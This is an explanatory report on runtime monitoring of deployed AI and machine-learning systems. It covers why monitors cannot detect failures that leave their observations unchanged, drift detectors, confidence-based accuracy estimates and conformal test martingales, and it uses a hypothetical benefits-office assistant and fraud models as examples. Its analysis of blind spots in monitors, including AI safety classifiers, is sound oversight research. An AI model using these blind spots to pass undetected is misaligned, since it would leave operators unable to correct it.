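# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI systems and the failures it cannot detect

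## What a runtime monitor observes and when it can raise an alarm

Runtime monitoring means watching a system while people use it and raising an alarm when something seems to have gone wrong. Operators of web services did this long before they ran AI systems. A monitor for an AI system can observe users' questions, the system's answers, the tools it calls, the account it uses, and sometimes the numbers inside the model. The alarm goes to a person or another program that can stop the system, correct it, or investigate.

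Testing before release is easier than monitoring because a tester chooses the questions and usually has the right answers, which makes errors simple to count. A monitor gets whatever users ask, and for most of it nobody has written down the right answer. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, draws a similar distinction for software in general. Model checking, a standard way of proving a system correct in advance, covers every run that a model of the system allows, whereas runtime verification covers only the run under way. The monitor typically receives only part of what has happened so far in that run. An investigator working after the fact can look for documents and witnesses and starts from a harm that somebody has noticed, but a monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm without that hint.

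*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), uses a broader definition. It counts as monitoring any measurement, continuous or not, of an AI system and its immediate components once the system is at least partly operational, so a yearly field study would qualify. In the narrower sense used here, monitoring must be able to raise an alarm while the system runs. The report sorts the field into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. It describes what practitioners find hard but does not measure how often monitoring fails.

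They list three barriers under functionality: a lack of good ground truth, the difficulty of detecting drift and declining performance, and the overhead of tracking a system over long periods. Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome, established independently of the system, and a label is the recorded ground truth for one case. They add that practitioners lack settled ways to establish baselines and lack thresholds for how far a system may deviate from them. One workshop attendee asked "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The example below concerns a similar question.

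### Observations, reference and decision rule

In this report, a monitor is a procedure that uses observations of a running system to decide whether to raise an alarm. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, write it as M(h) = g(φ(h)), where h is the full history of what has happened, φ selects the part that reaches the monitor, and g makes the decision. No improvement to g can recover what φ leaves out. The decision rule also needs a reference, which is often a baseline, the record of behaviour that the operator takes as normal, but can also be a written rule.

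*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that opens an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within 60 minutes. The observation is the share of failed calls, the reference is the 4% limit, and the rule compares the two. Lowering the limit or shortening the time window makes the monitor more sensitive but produces more false alarms, which are alarms raised while the system works properly. Raising the limit produces more misses, which are failures that raise no alarm. Two rates summarise this trade-off. The detection rate is the share of failing cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases where the system works properly that raise one.

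No setting of that limit helps detect a call that succeeds but returns a bad answer. In 14.5% of the severe generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, the service returned a result without an error, but the output was invalid or a content filter had malfunctioned. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of all generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. The data run from June 2020 to February 2024, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so immature monitoring explains some of the difference. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, has a category for "silent" failures, in which the system returns the normal status code and passes every standard health check but gets the task wrong.

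A monitor can raise an alarm when an observation departs from the reference, such as when the share of failed calls climbs past 4%. It can also raise one when two observations that should agree conflict, such as readings from two temperature sensors in the same room or two sampled answers to the same question. If neither happens, the monitor has no grounds for an alarm.

### A hypothetical example: the benefits office

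Suppose a public benefits office runs an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day. The assistant searches an index of official documents and writes its answers from what it finds. On 1 July the income limit for a benefit rises from $2,000 to $2,200 a month, but nobody updates the index. On 3 July a woman with a monthly income of $2,100 asks whether she can apply, and the assistant wrongly answers that her income is too high.

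That answer is a misleading output, meaning one that would lead a reasonable user to a false belief, whether or not the system represents it as false. The assistant does not have to intend to deceive, and in this case the sentence was true three days earlier.

The monitor observes nothing different after 1 July. Users ask the same mix of questions as in June, and the search finds the same page with the same similarity score. The model writes the same sentence, as confidently as before and in the same time, and the server returns its normal status code. Five samples of the answer all give the old limit. The assistant uses only the tools it may use, under its own account. Even the activations inside the model match those of June. The assistant's answer depends on the question, the index, the model's weights and some random draws. None of these changed on 1 July, so nothing that a program can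 compute from them changed either. The relation between questions and correct answers did change (concept drift), but none of the monitor's observations cover that relation.

News of the higher limit might bring more questions about it, and a monitor of incoming questions would register the rise. But the same questions would arrive if the office had refreshed its index, so the rise shows that July differs from June, not whether the answers are right. Comparing answers with a June baseline is even less useful. That monitor raises no alarm about the outdated assistant, but it would have raised one if the office had refreshed the index, because the answers would have correctly moved from $2,000 to $2,200. To detect the error, it would need to distinguish a July in which the law changed from one in which it did not, but the assistant gives the old limit in both and the logs are the same.

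Search may still return outdated text after the new text is added to the index. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well, so the match score can't be used to tell which is out of date. In *StaleBench* (2026), search returned the outdated version 53% of the time in tests on real facts.

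The office also cannot rely on the model to know the law from its training. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models outdated documents on questions they had answered correctly without any document. With no instruction to trust the document, one Llama model then got 30% of these questions wrong, and one Qwen model got 37% wrong. In a separate stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers by GPT-5.5.

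To tell the two Julys apart, the office needs an observation that differs between them. Complaints might differ, because an applicant who has read about the new limit may write in. A caseworker may also notice that eligible people have stopped applying. But a person who believes the wrong answer has little reason to complain, and there is little feedback to begin with. An attendee at one of the workshops told Rao and colleagues that users would probably ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them.

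The new statute is a much more informative observation. A program that compares the limit in the statute with the limit in the assistant's answers finds a conflict on the first day, if it has the right text and the date that text takes effect. The second condition matters. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models only the dates, the models changed their use of old documents very little. When a sentence stated when the old rule stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases and the larger Llama model in 47. Labelled samples of the answers would also resolve the ambiguity, but someone would have to spend time labelling them.

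*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes incidental failures from structural ones. A failure is incidental if the available signals would reveal it but the operator has not deployed the right monitor. It is structural if no function of the available signals can separate it from normal operation. The paper discusses the Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. No component compared the chatbot's claims with the airline's actual policy. Since the airline had its actual policy available, the failure looks incidental. The benefits office's failure is structural as long as its monitor has only the assistant's logs, and becomes incidental once the office counts the statute among its signals.

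### Why a better decision rule does not help

An undetectable failure is one under which everything that a given monitor observes has the same distribution as in correct operation. The term is always relative to that monitor. The argument that such a failure defeats every decision rule is short:

1. Whether a monitor raises an alarm depends only on its observations, and perhaps on a random draw that has nothing to do with the failure.
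2. Under the failure, the observations have the same distribution as in correct operation.
3. Therefore an alarm is exactly as probable under the failure as in correct operation: the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate.

If a failure doesn't change what the monitor observes, a monitor that raises an alarm on 1% of sound days will also raise one on 1% of failing days. The benefits office can detect 90% of failing days only by accepting alarms on 90% of sound days. Replacing a simple threshold with a large language model changes the alarm rule g but not what the monitor observes, φ, so the two rates remain equal.

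Bollig gives a version without probabilities. An observer receives a signal p at every step but cannot observe errors directly. In one system, p continues forever after an error, so runs with and without errors look identical and no procedure can diagnose the error. In another, a new signal r eventually follows every error and never appears without one. That system is diagnosable, but there is no limit on how long r may take to arrive. A complaint to the benefits office is similar to r, but an error may never lead to a complaint, and people also complain about correct answers.

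### When the distributions differ a little

Premise 2 invites an obvious reply. Exact equality is rare, and a real failure usually disturbs something. The reply is fair, and a more general result meets it. Write P₀ for the distribution of the monitor's observations in correct operation and P₁ for their distribution under the failure. Then, as Cao and colleagues state,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀),

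where TV is the total variation distance: the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The proof takes one step. "The monitor raises an alarm" is an event, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than the largest difference there is. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same observation. At 0 the earlier argument returns as a special case.

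To illustrate the distance with invented numbers, suppose the benefits office also tracks the number of complaints per day and sorts days into three groups.

| Complaints in a day | Correct operation | Failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Some | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Many | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, which is 20 points, or 0.2. If the office raises an alarm on every day with some or many complaints, it catches 50% of failing days and raises false alarms on 30% of sound ones, a difference of 20 points. If it raises an alarm only on days with many complaints, the rates are 20% and 10%, a difference of 10 points. No rule based on this daily count can achieve a difference greater than 20 points.

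In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) expresses the same limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound cases that pass without an alarm. Balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV, which is 60% here, compared with 50% for guessing. The best rule reaches this limit by raising an alarm on exactly those observations that are more likely under the failure than in sound cases.

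More data can improve on this, because the bound applies to the whole record that the monitor uses, and correct operation and the failure can differ more over many days than over one. Suppose the office counts the days with some or many complaints over a 25-day period, and that the days are independent. It should expect 7.5 such days in correct operation and 12.5 under the failure. An alarm at ten or more catches about 89% of failures, with false alarms in about 19% of sound periods. However, the longer record delays detection, and the assistant answers 250,000 questions in 25 days.

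The number of observations needed to tell two distributions apart rises steeply as the distance between them shrinks. Xu shows that it can be on the order of 1/ε² for a distance of ε. That is about 25 observations at a distance of 0.2 and about 2,500 at 0.02, or nearly seven years of daily counts. At a distance of zero, no number of observations is enough. If the assistant's logs have the same distribution whether or not the law changed, then so does a full year of logs, and even with 3.65 million answered questions the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

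### Adding observations

The limit depends on what reaches the monitor, so an operator can raise it by observing more, for example by having a person read the output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents in a personal-assistant system that had 4,286 unit tests. In one, an error page leaked into the material a model was summarising, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened. Somebody reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the tests and health checks mostly reported nothing wrong. Wu selected the incidents because they were silent, so the 70% figure cannot be generalised to all failures. It does suggest that the reader could compare the output with knowledge the automatic checks lacked.

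To measure the effect of extra observations, Cao and colleagues had AI agents write programs for five tasks and, in some formats, runtime checks as well. The researchers then froze the programs and changed the environment. The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52% of the resulting failures in the submarine game Seaquest and 64% in a task that manages the capacity of a simulated web service. One Seaquest check tested whether reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. After a change that made divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never gave a verdict and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. When Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics of the recorded variables, only 4% of failures went undetected in each of these two tasks. Most of the failures that the checks had missed were therefore visible in parts of the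 records that the checks did not use.

A third task, compiling a daily report from app data, is closer to the benefits office because the program cannot observe whether its report is correct. New Codex programs missed 95% of failures there. Once the instructions explained that only a broken check would call the agent back, Codex wrote checks that compared the answers of independent calls to the apps. Conflicts between those answers exposed every failure in the test, though the 95% interval for the miss rate extends to 37%.

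Cao and colleagues also built a general monitor from records of normal runs. It raised an alarm whenever the recorded statistics left their usual range. The monitor missed 5% of failures in Seaquest and none in the web-service task. But it also raised alarms in 69% and 52%, respectively, of the cases in which the environment had changed and the program kept working, so someone still had to check whether an alarm meant a failure.

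## Drift detection without ground truth

Long before they used language models, banks, insurers and hospitals used models whose answers they couldn't check right away. A fraud model approves or blocks a card payment at once, but the bank may wait weeks for a customer to report a theft. Until then, a common substitute for checking the answers is drift detection, which compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when they differ.

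### Three kinds of drift

Let X stand for what a model receives about a case and Y for the correct answer. For a card payment, X might include the amount, the shop and the country, while Y is either "fraudulent" or "legitimate". The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination and has two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X).

P(X) describes which inputs arrive, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

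Covariate drift is a change in P(X). During the holiday season, a bank might receive more payments from abroad, while each kind of payment remains as likely to be fraudulent as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). If thieves switch to small supermarket purchases, those payments, which were almost always legitimate, become more likely to be fraudulent. A shift in class frequencies is a change in P(Y), such as a rise in the share of payments that are fraudulent. The use of these terms varies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) calls any change in the joint distribution concept drift, and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift".

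A shift in class frequencies usually changes both the distribution of inputs and the probability of each class given an input, but it may change one far more than the other. Suppose half of all fraudulent payments and a tenth of legitimate ones come from abroad. If fraud rises from 2% to 4% of payments and nothing else changes, the share of payments from abroad rises from 10.8% to 11.6%, while the chance that a foreign payment is fraudulent rises from 9% to 17%.

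### How a detector works without labels

Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, describe a design that most detectors share:

1. Keep a reference window of older data and a second window of the most recent data.
2. Summarise each window, for example by its standard deviation or by clusters (some detectors skip this step).
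3. Measure how much the two windows differ.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold or if a statistical test finds it unlikely to be chance.

The reference window can stay fixed or slide forward behind the recent one. If it slides, a slow change enters both windows, so the difference between them may stay small. Larger windows reduce noise but delay detection. None of the publications that Lukats and colleagues reviewed discussed how to choose window sizes so that the reference represents a stable period.

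The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare the windows, one numerical feature at a time. For every value v, it takes the share of cases at or below v in each window, F_ref(v) and F_new(v). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. If 60% of the older payments but only 52% of the recent ones are $50 or less, D is at least 0.08. With 1,000 payments in each window, chance alone produces a D above 0.061 in about 5% of comparisons, so a D of 0.08 raises an alarm in a test at the 5% level. With 100,000 payments in each window, a D just over 0.006 is enough to raise one.

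The population stability index, which is popular in finance, works with bins. If pᵢ is the share of reference cases in bin i and qᵢ is the share of recent cases, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose a bank sorts payments into three bins by amount:

| Amount | Reference | Recent | Difference | ln(ratio) | Term |
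|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb that values below 0.1 mean a very slight change and values above 0.2 a significant one. The bank would raise no alarm under this rule, even though the share of high-value payments has grown by half.

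These limits ignore the amount of data, a criticism that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses for credit scoring, where the upper limit is often 0.25. Chance alone can produce a higher index when samples are smaller or there are more bins. With ten bins and 100 cases in each window, chance pushes the index above 0.2 in roughly a third of comparisons. With three bins and 10,000 cases in each window, the index exceeds 0.002 by chance in fewer than 1% of comparisons. In the second case, an index of 0.06 would be clear evidence of a change but still far below the alarm level.

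### Why concept drift can leave no trace

Both methods compare inputs, but an operator can also apply them to the model's outputs. If the model is unchanged, its output is a function f(X) of the input, so P(X) determines the distribution of the outputs, the share of payments that the model blocks, its average confidence and how often it agrees with a second unchanged model. If only P(Y|X) changes, all of these keep the same distribution, and the failure is undetectable, in the sense defined earlier, for a monitor that uses only these observations.

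Suppose small supermarket purchases make up 10% of a bank's payments, and the fraudulent share of them rises from 0.1% to 5%. Fraud of this kind then rises from 1 to 50 in every 10,000 payments. If the fraudulent purchases replace honest ones, no input or score changes. If they are added to the honest ones, small supermarket purchases rise from 10% to 10.4% of payments, which gives a stability index of about 0.0002.

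Some detectors concentrate on the inputs that matter most to the model. Sethi and Kantardzic, in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), track how many cases fall close to the classifier's decision boundary, where its answers are least certain. This can reveal concept drift that also moves cases towards or away from the boundary. But the number of cases near a fixed boundary depends only on P(X), so this method also misses concept drift that leaves P(X) unchanged.

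### An experiment on fraud data

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested label-free monitoring on 590,540 real online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The data cover 182 days, which Solozobov divided into six 30-day windows. He trained a simple fraud model on the first window, which also served as the reference. In the other five, three kinds of monitor tracked the model's scores, its uncertainty and 52 input features.

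Solozobov then altered copies of the five windows in three ways, with the changes growing from window to window:

- For covariate drift, he added random noise to three features and left the labels alone.
- For mixed drift, he added somewhat less noise and also flipped 3% to 30% of the labels.
- For concept drift, he relabelled a growing share of fraudulent transactions as legitimate and left every feature alone. This pushed the observed fraud rate from 3.6% in the first of the five windows to 0.2% in the last.

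The last alteration leaves P(X) unchanged but also changes the class frequencies, so it is not pure concept drift. A score between 0 and 1 combines the monitors' readings with how complete and recent the available labels are. Drift counted as detected if it lowered this score by more than 0.05 relative to the unaltered window.

| Window | No injected drift | Covariate drift | Mixed drift | Concept drift |
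|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.751 | 0.653 | 0.655 | 0.751 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.497 | 0.509 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.439 | 0.460 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.456 | 0.306 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.294 | 0.105 | 0.159 | 0.294 |

By this criterion, the monitors detected covariate and mixed drift in all five windows and concept drift in none. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its fraud warnings that are correct, fell from 0.162 to 0.008 under concept drift.

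The result had to be zero because Solozobov changed only the labels, and the monitors used only the features and the output of an unchanged model, so their inputs stayed the same. The experiment confirms that the software behaves as expected, but it does not measure how often real fraud takes this form. Solozobov repeated the test on 1.37 million loans in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), and concept drift again changed none of the readings.

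The 100% detection rate also depends on comparing the altered data with an unaltered copy of the same month, which an operator does not have. Without any injected drift, the score fell by 0.144 between the first and second windows, mostly because the labels became older and scarcer. That drop is larger than the 0.098 caused by covariate drift in the first window. The feature monitor alone gave a clearer signal, falling from 0.95 to 0 in that window, but the injected noise was also strong.

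Solozobov lists other kinds of evidence he did not test, such as customer complaints, outcomes that arrive early and disagreement with other models. Complaints and early outcomes can reveal concept drift because they depend on Y as well as X.

### Detectors on data whose inputs do change

Lukats and colleagues ran seven label-free drift detectors on eleven real data streams. They state that such detectors cannot find a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and labels, unless the input distribution P(X) changes too. Many standard synthetic test streams change only P(Y|X), so the researchers had to build two new ones. Their benchmark therefore shows how well the detectors perform when drift is detectable from the inputs.

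Only one of the real streams had drift points known exactly enough to measure detection directly. It contained five abrupt changes in 52,848 observations. The detector with the best overall score, D3, trains a classifier to tell older observations from recent ones and raises an alarm if the classifier does this too well. D3 averaged 20,664 observations between false alarms but missed three of the five changes. Another detector, BNDM, found all five but raised false alarms more often, with an average of 4,927 observations between them. These results come from the best of many settings, chosen after the results were known, so an operator should expect worse.

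Cerqueira and colleagues show more directly what labels add. They injected drift into seven real datasets and ranked 14 detectors by how accurately they found it. The detectors included two versions of one algorithm, ABCD. One version monitored the classifier's errors, which requires labels, and the other monitored only the inputs. The table gives each version's average rank for abrupt drift, where 1 is best.

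| Injected change | ABCD on errors | ABCD on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the input features | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Remove cases with high values of one feature | 8.1 | 12.7 |
| Remove some cases of one class | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| Relabel one class as another | 3.6 | 13.1 |

Relabelling does not change the inputs, so the input version was bound to rank poorly on it. Its poor ranks in the two middle rows are more informative, because removing cases generally does change P(X). A detector that monitors inputs can only detect drift that changes them, and it may miss even that. The error version also had an advantage that few operators have, because the experiment supplied every label immediately.

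### Alarms for harmless drift

Drift detectors also raise false alarms, because inputs can change without making the model less accurate. In the stability-index example, suppose the model gets 2% of low, 5% of medium and 20% of high-value payments wrong. When the bins move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, its error rate rises from 6.5% to 8.3%. If they later move back, it falls to 6.5% again. The index is 0.06 both times, because swapping the two distributions does not change it.

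Drift tests on large samples often raise alarms over unimportant differences. Solozobov's study of loans cites an investigation of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an ambiguous drift alarm. A web shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave. When the shop advertises to young people, the age distribution of its customers changes, but the rule the model learned still works. When a competitor does the same, the shop's young customers visit different pages and start to leave, so the rule fails. Input monitoring detects drift in both cases, but without labels it cannot show which event made the model less accurate.

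One proposal is to ask a shop's marketing staff and other experts in advance which events might occur and how each would change the model's inputs. When drift appears, a program calculates which event explains it best. In simulations, the program's accuracy depended on how good the experts' estimates were. If two events would change the inputs in the same way, the data cannot separate them, and the result depends on how likely the experts thought each event was. If one of those events is a competitor's campaign, the shop could settle the question more easily by finding out whether the competitor has launched one, which is information from outside the model's data.

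### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Estimating the model's accuracy directly is a better way to handle harmless drift. Confidence-based performance estimation does this by averaging the model's confidence in its answers. The model must be calibrated, so that, for example, 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. If calibration holds on current data, the average is an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

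Suppose a fraud model classifies 1,000 payments, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 60%. Its estimated accuracy is its average confidence, (760 + 120) / 1,000, or 88%. If harder payments then arrive and the split becomes 500 and 500, the estimate falls to 77.5%. As long as the model remains calibrated, its accuracy has really fallen, and the operator can tell without new labels. If the payments become easier instead, the estimate rises and the operator can ignore the drift.

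Now suppose the inputs stay the same but thieves learn to imitate the payments that the model finds easiest:

| Confidence | Payments | Correct according to the estimate | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 600 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 720 (72%) |

The estimate is still 88%, because the model's confidence depends only on the inputs. This is 16 points too high, and the method's output doesn't reveal the error. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) lists the absence of concept drift among the method's assumptions and mentions preliminary experiments on other real datasets in which concept drift made the estimates less accurate. The same condition applies when the monitored model is itself a safety monitor. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses averaged confidence to estimate how often an AI safety classifier's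 verdicts are correct, and warns that the guarantee holds "within calibration, not through drift".

Covariate drift can break calibration too. Suppose the 800 payments with 95% confidence are half domestic and half foreign. The model gets 99% of the domestic payments right and 91% of the foreign ones, so its average accuracy is 95%, which matches its confidence. If foreign payments replace all the domestic ones and the model still reports 95%, the estimate for this group is 760 correct answers, but the true number is 728.

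Importance weighting can correct this. It weights each labelled reference case by the frequency of such cases in recent data divided by their frequency in the reference data. Foreign payments then count for more, and recalibrating on the weighted cases lowers the stated confidence to 91%. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) uses a method of this kind. The method gave the best estimates in a comparison on more than 900 combinations of US census datasets and models, according to Kivimäki's slides, *Confidence-based monitoring* (2025). According to the same slides, it may fail under concept drift and on inputs of a kind that the reference data do not contain. For example, a bank that has never seen a payment from a certain country has no labelled cases from there to reweight.

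### Predicting errors with a second model

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the errors of the first. This can be easier than predicting the right answer, because it may be enough to recognise groups of cases on which the first model does badly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use labelled data to train the second model to predict, from the input, how large the first model's error will be.
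2. On other labelled data, choose a threshold for the predicted error. Cases above it are suspects. The threshold should catch as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of suspects with low error below a limit, such as 20%.
3. In operation, track the share of suspects. Subtract the share of false suspects measured on the labelled data and a margin for sampling error. The result is a cautious estimate of the share of high-error cases.
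4. Raise an alarm when this estimate is clearly above the share in the labelled data.

The margin in step 3 remains valid however often the operator checks, so checking after every case does not make false alarms accumulate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, provided that suspect cases with low error become no more common, on average, than they were in the labelled data.

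In one experiment on US census data, the first model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data and tested it on the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. Their method detected 48% of the shifts that increased the model's error, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts, and 19% of its alarms were false. The second model, which predicts the first model's errors, does not have to be accurate for the method to work. In separate tests with artificial shifts, the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, yet the method detected 83% of harmful shifts.

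The method therefore handles harmless drift well, but it missed about half of the harmful shifts in the census data. The assumption explains part of this, because it limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection. If thieves change their behaviour while P(X) stays the same, the second model produces the same share of suspects as before, so the alarm rate won't rise even if the assumption holds perfectly. Some of the missed shifts may have been of this kind, since people with the same job and education can earn different amounts in different states, but the experiment does not separate the causes.

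### What unlabelled data cannot determine

All of these methods need an assumption about how the data change, and *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is unavoidable. Suppose an operator knows the old joint distribution of inputs and answers and the new distribution of inputs perfectly. The operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the change, leaves exactly one possible P(Y|X) for the new data.

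Anyone who knows the new P(X) and P(Y|X) can calculate a classifier's accuracy. But suppose two different versions of P(Y|X), A and B, both fit everything the operator knows. A classifier could then give, for each input, an answer that is at least as probable under A as under B, and more probable under A wherever the two differ. This classifier is more accurate under A than under B, but the operator has the same information in both cases, so no method can return the right accuracy for both.

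In a hypothetical example, a bank's model flags every payment from abroad as fraud and uses no other input. Last month, 100 of 1,000 payments were fraudulent. The model flagged 170 payments, 80 of them fraudulent. This month it flags 240 of 1,000.

If this is covariate drift, a foreign payment is as likely to be fraudulent as before, so about 113 of the 240 flags are correct and the model's accuracy is 85.5%. If fraud has instead doubled, with thieves and honest customers behaving as before, 160 flags are correct and the accuracy is 88%. Either change would produce exactly 240 flags. If the bank also allows for concept drift, the number of correct flags could be anything from 0 to 240.

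Garg and colleagues use a model's confidence to estimate its error rate on new, unlabelled cases. They choose a threshold so that the share of labelled cases with confidence below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. For example, if a model gets 12% of the labelled cases wrong, the threshold is set so that 12% of them fall below it, and if 20% of the new cases fall below it, the estimated error rate is 20%. Across a range of image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

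This is consistent with the proof. Many of the tests used altered or newly collected images, and the relation between inputs and correct answers hardly changed, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. In fraud detection and benefit decisions, that relation can change, because thieves adapt and legislatures amend the law. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes instead that only the class frequencies and a few features change together, and proves that this is also enough to determine the accuracy. The bank cannot tell from its unlabelled payments which assumption is true, so it has to collect labels by investigating some of the 240 flagged payments.

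## Anomaly detection and the information a score discards

Drift detectors compare whole groups of cases, so an alarm does not identify which payments a bank should investigate. Anomaly detection instead compares each new case with reference data and computes an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the case is. An operator can investigate the cases with the highest scores, or combine many scores into a test for drift.

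### Anomalies, drift and errors

An anomaly is an unusual case, drift is a change in the population of cases, and an error is a wrong output. A bank can encounter each without the other two:

- Anomaly only: a customer buys a $40,000 car by card. About one payment in 100,000 looks like this, the same as last year, and the fraud model correctly approves it.
- Drift only: supermarket payments rise from 20% to 30% of the total. Each one is ordinary, and the model classifies the additional ones correctly.
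- Error only: a thief buys $40 of groceries with a stolen card, and the model approves the payment. Thieves did this just as often last year.

An anomaly detector would flag the car but not the groceries. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes anomalies from drift. An outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, in which case no drift has occurred.

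### From a score to an alarm

A simple anomaly score is the distance from a new case to the most similar reference case. The operator sets a threshold, for example one that 1% of the reference cases exceed. A bank with 10,000 payments a day then gets about 100 alarms a day even if nothing has changed. If the share of payments above the threshold rises to 1.5%, the operator can't detect the change from any single alarm.

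A conformal test martingale combines the evidence from many cases and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe the procedure:

1. Apply a fixed function A to each case z, which gives a score α = A(z). If the operator knows the correct answer, z can include it.
2. Turn the newest score into a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are lower. A random number breaks ties.
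3. Bet on the p-values. Start with a capital of 1. Before each case, choose a number ε between −1 and 1, and afterwards multiply the capital by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold such as 100.

If nothing has changed, every order of the cases is equally probable, a property called exchangeability. The newest of 100 scores is then as likely to be the highest as the lowest or the 37th, so the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. They are also independent. The bet is therefore fair, meaning that the average multiplier is exactly 1. With ε = 1, for example, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6.

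Under Ville's inequality (1939), the capital in such a game has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the test runs. If cases become more unusual and the p-values stay near 0.9, the capital grows by 40% per case and passes 100 after 14 cases.

Capital tends to shrink while nothing changes, so a later change takes longer to detect. Vovk and colleagues therefore also measure how much the capital has grown since its lowest point. This method limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance of ever raising one. With a threshold of 10,000, the expected wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 cases.

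A test of the method used models trained to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then switched the inputs to red wines. The table gives the median number of red wines seen before an alarm at a threshold of 100.

| Score | Model | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rating minus prediction | Random forest | 70 |
| Size of that difference, without its sign | Random forest | 222 |
| Size of that difference, without its sign | Support vector regression | 720 |
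| Distance to the nearest training wine, ignoring the rating | None | 29 |

The betting rule was the same throughout, so the delays differ because the scores keep different information about the wines.

A poor betting rule can also miss a change. The rule in these tests gains only if the average p-value differs from 0.5. Suppose that after a change half of the p-values are 0.25 and half are 0.75. Each pair of one low and one high value multiplies the capital by 0.75 × 1.25, or about 0.94, whether ε is 1 or −1. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) adds curved bets that respond to changes in the spread and shape of the p-values. A multiplier of 6p(1 − p), for example, would increase the capital by 12.5% per case here. Such a bet works because the p-values are no longer uniform. If they stay uniform after a change, no bet can be expected to gain.

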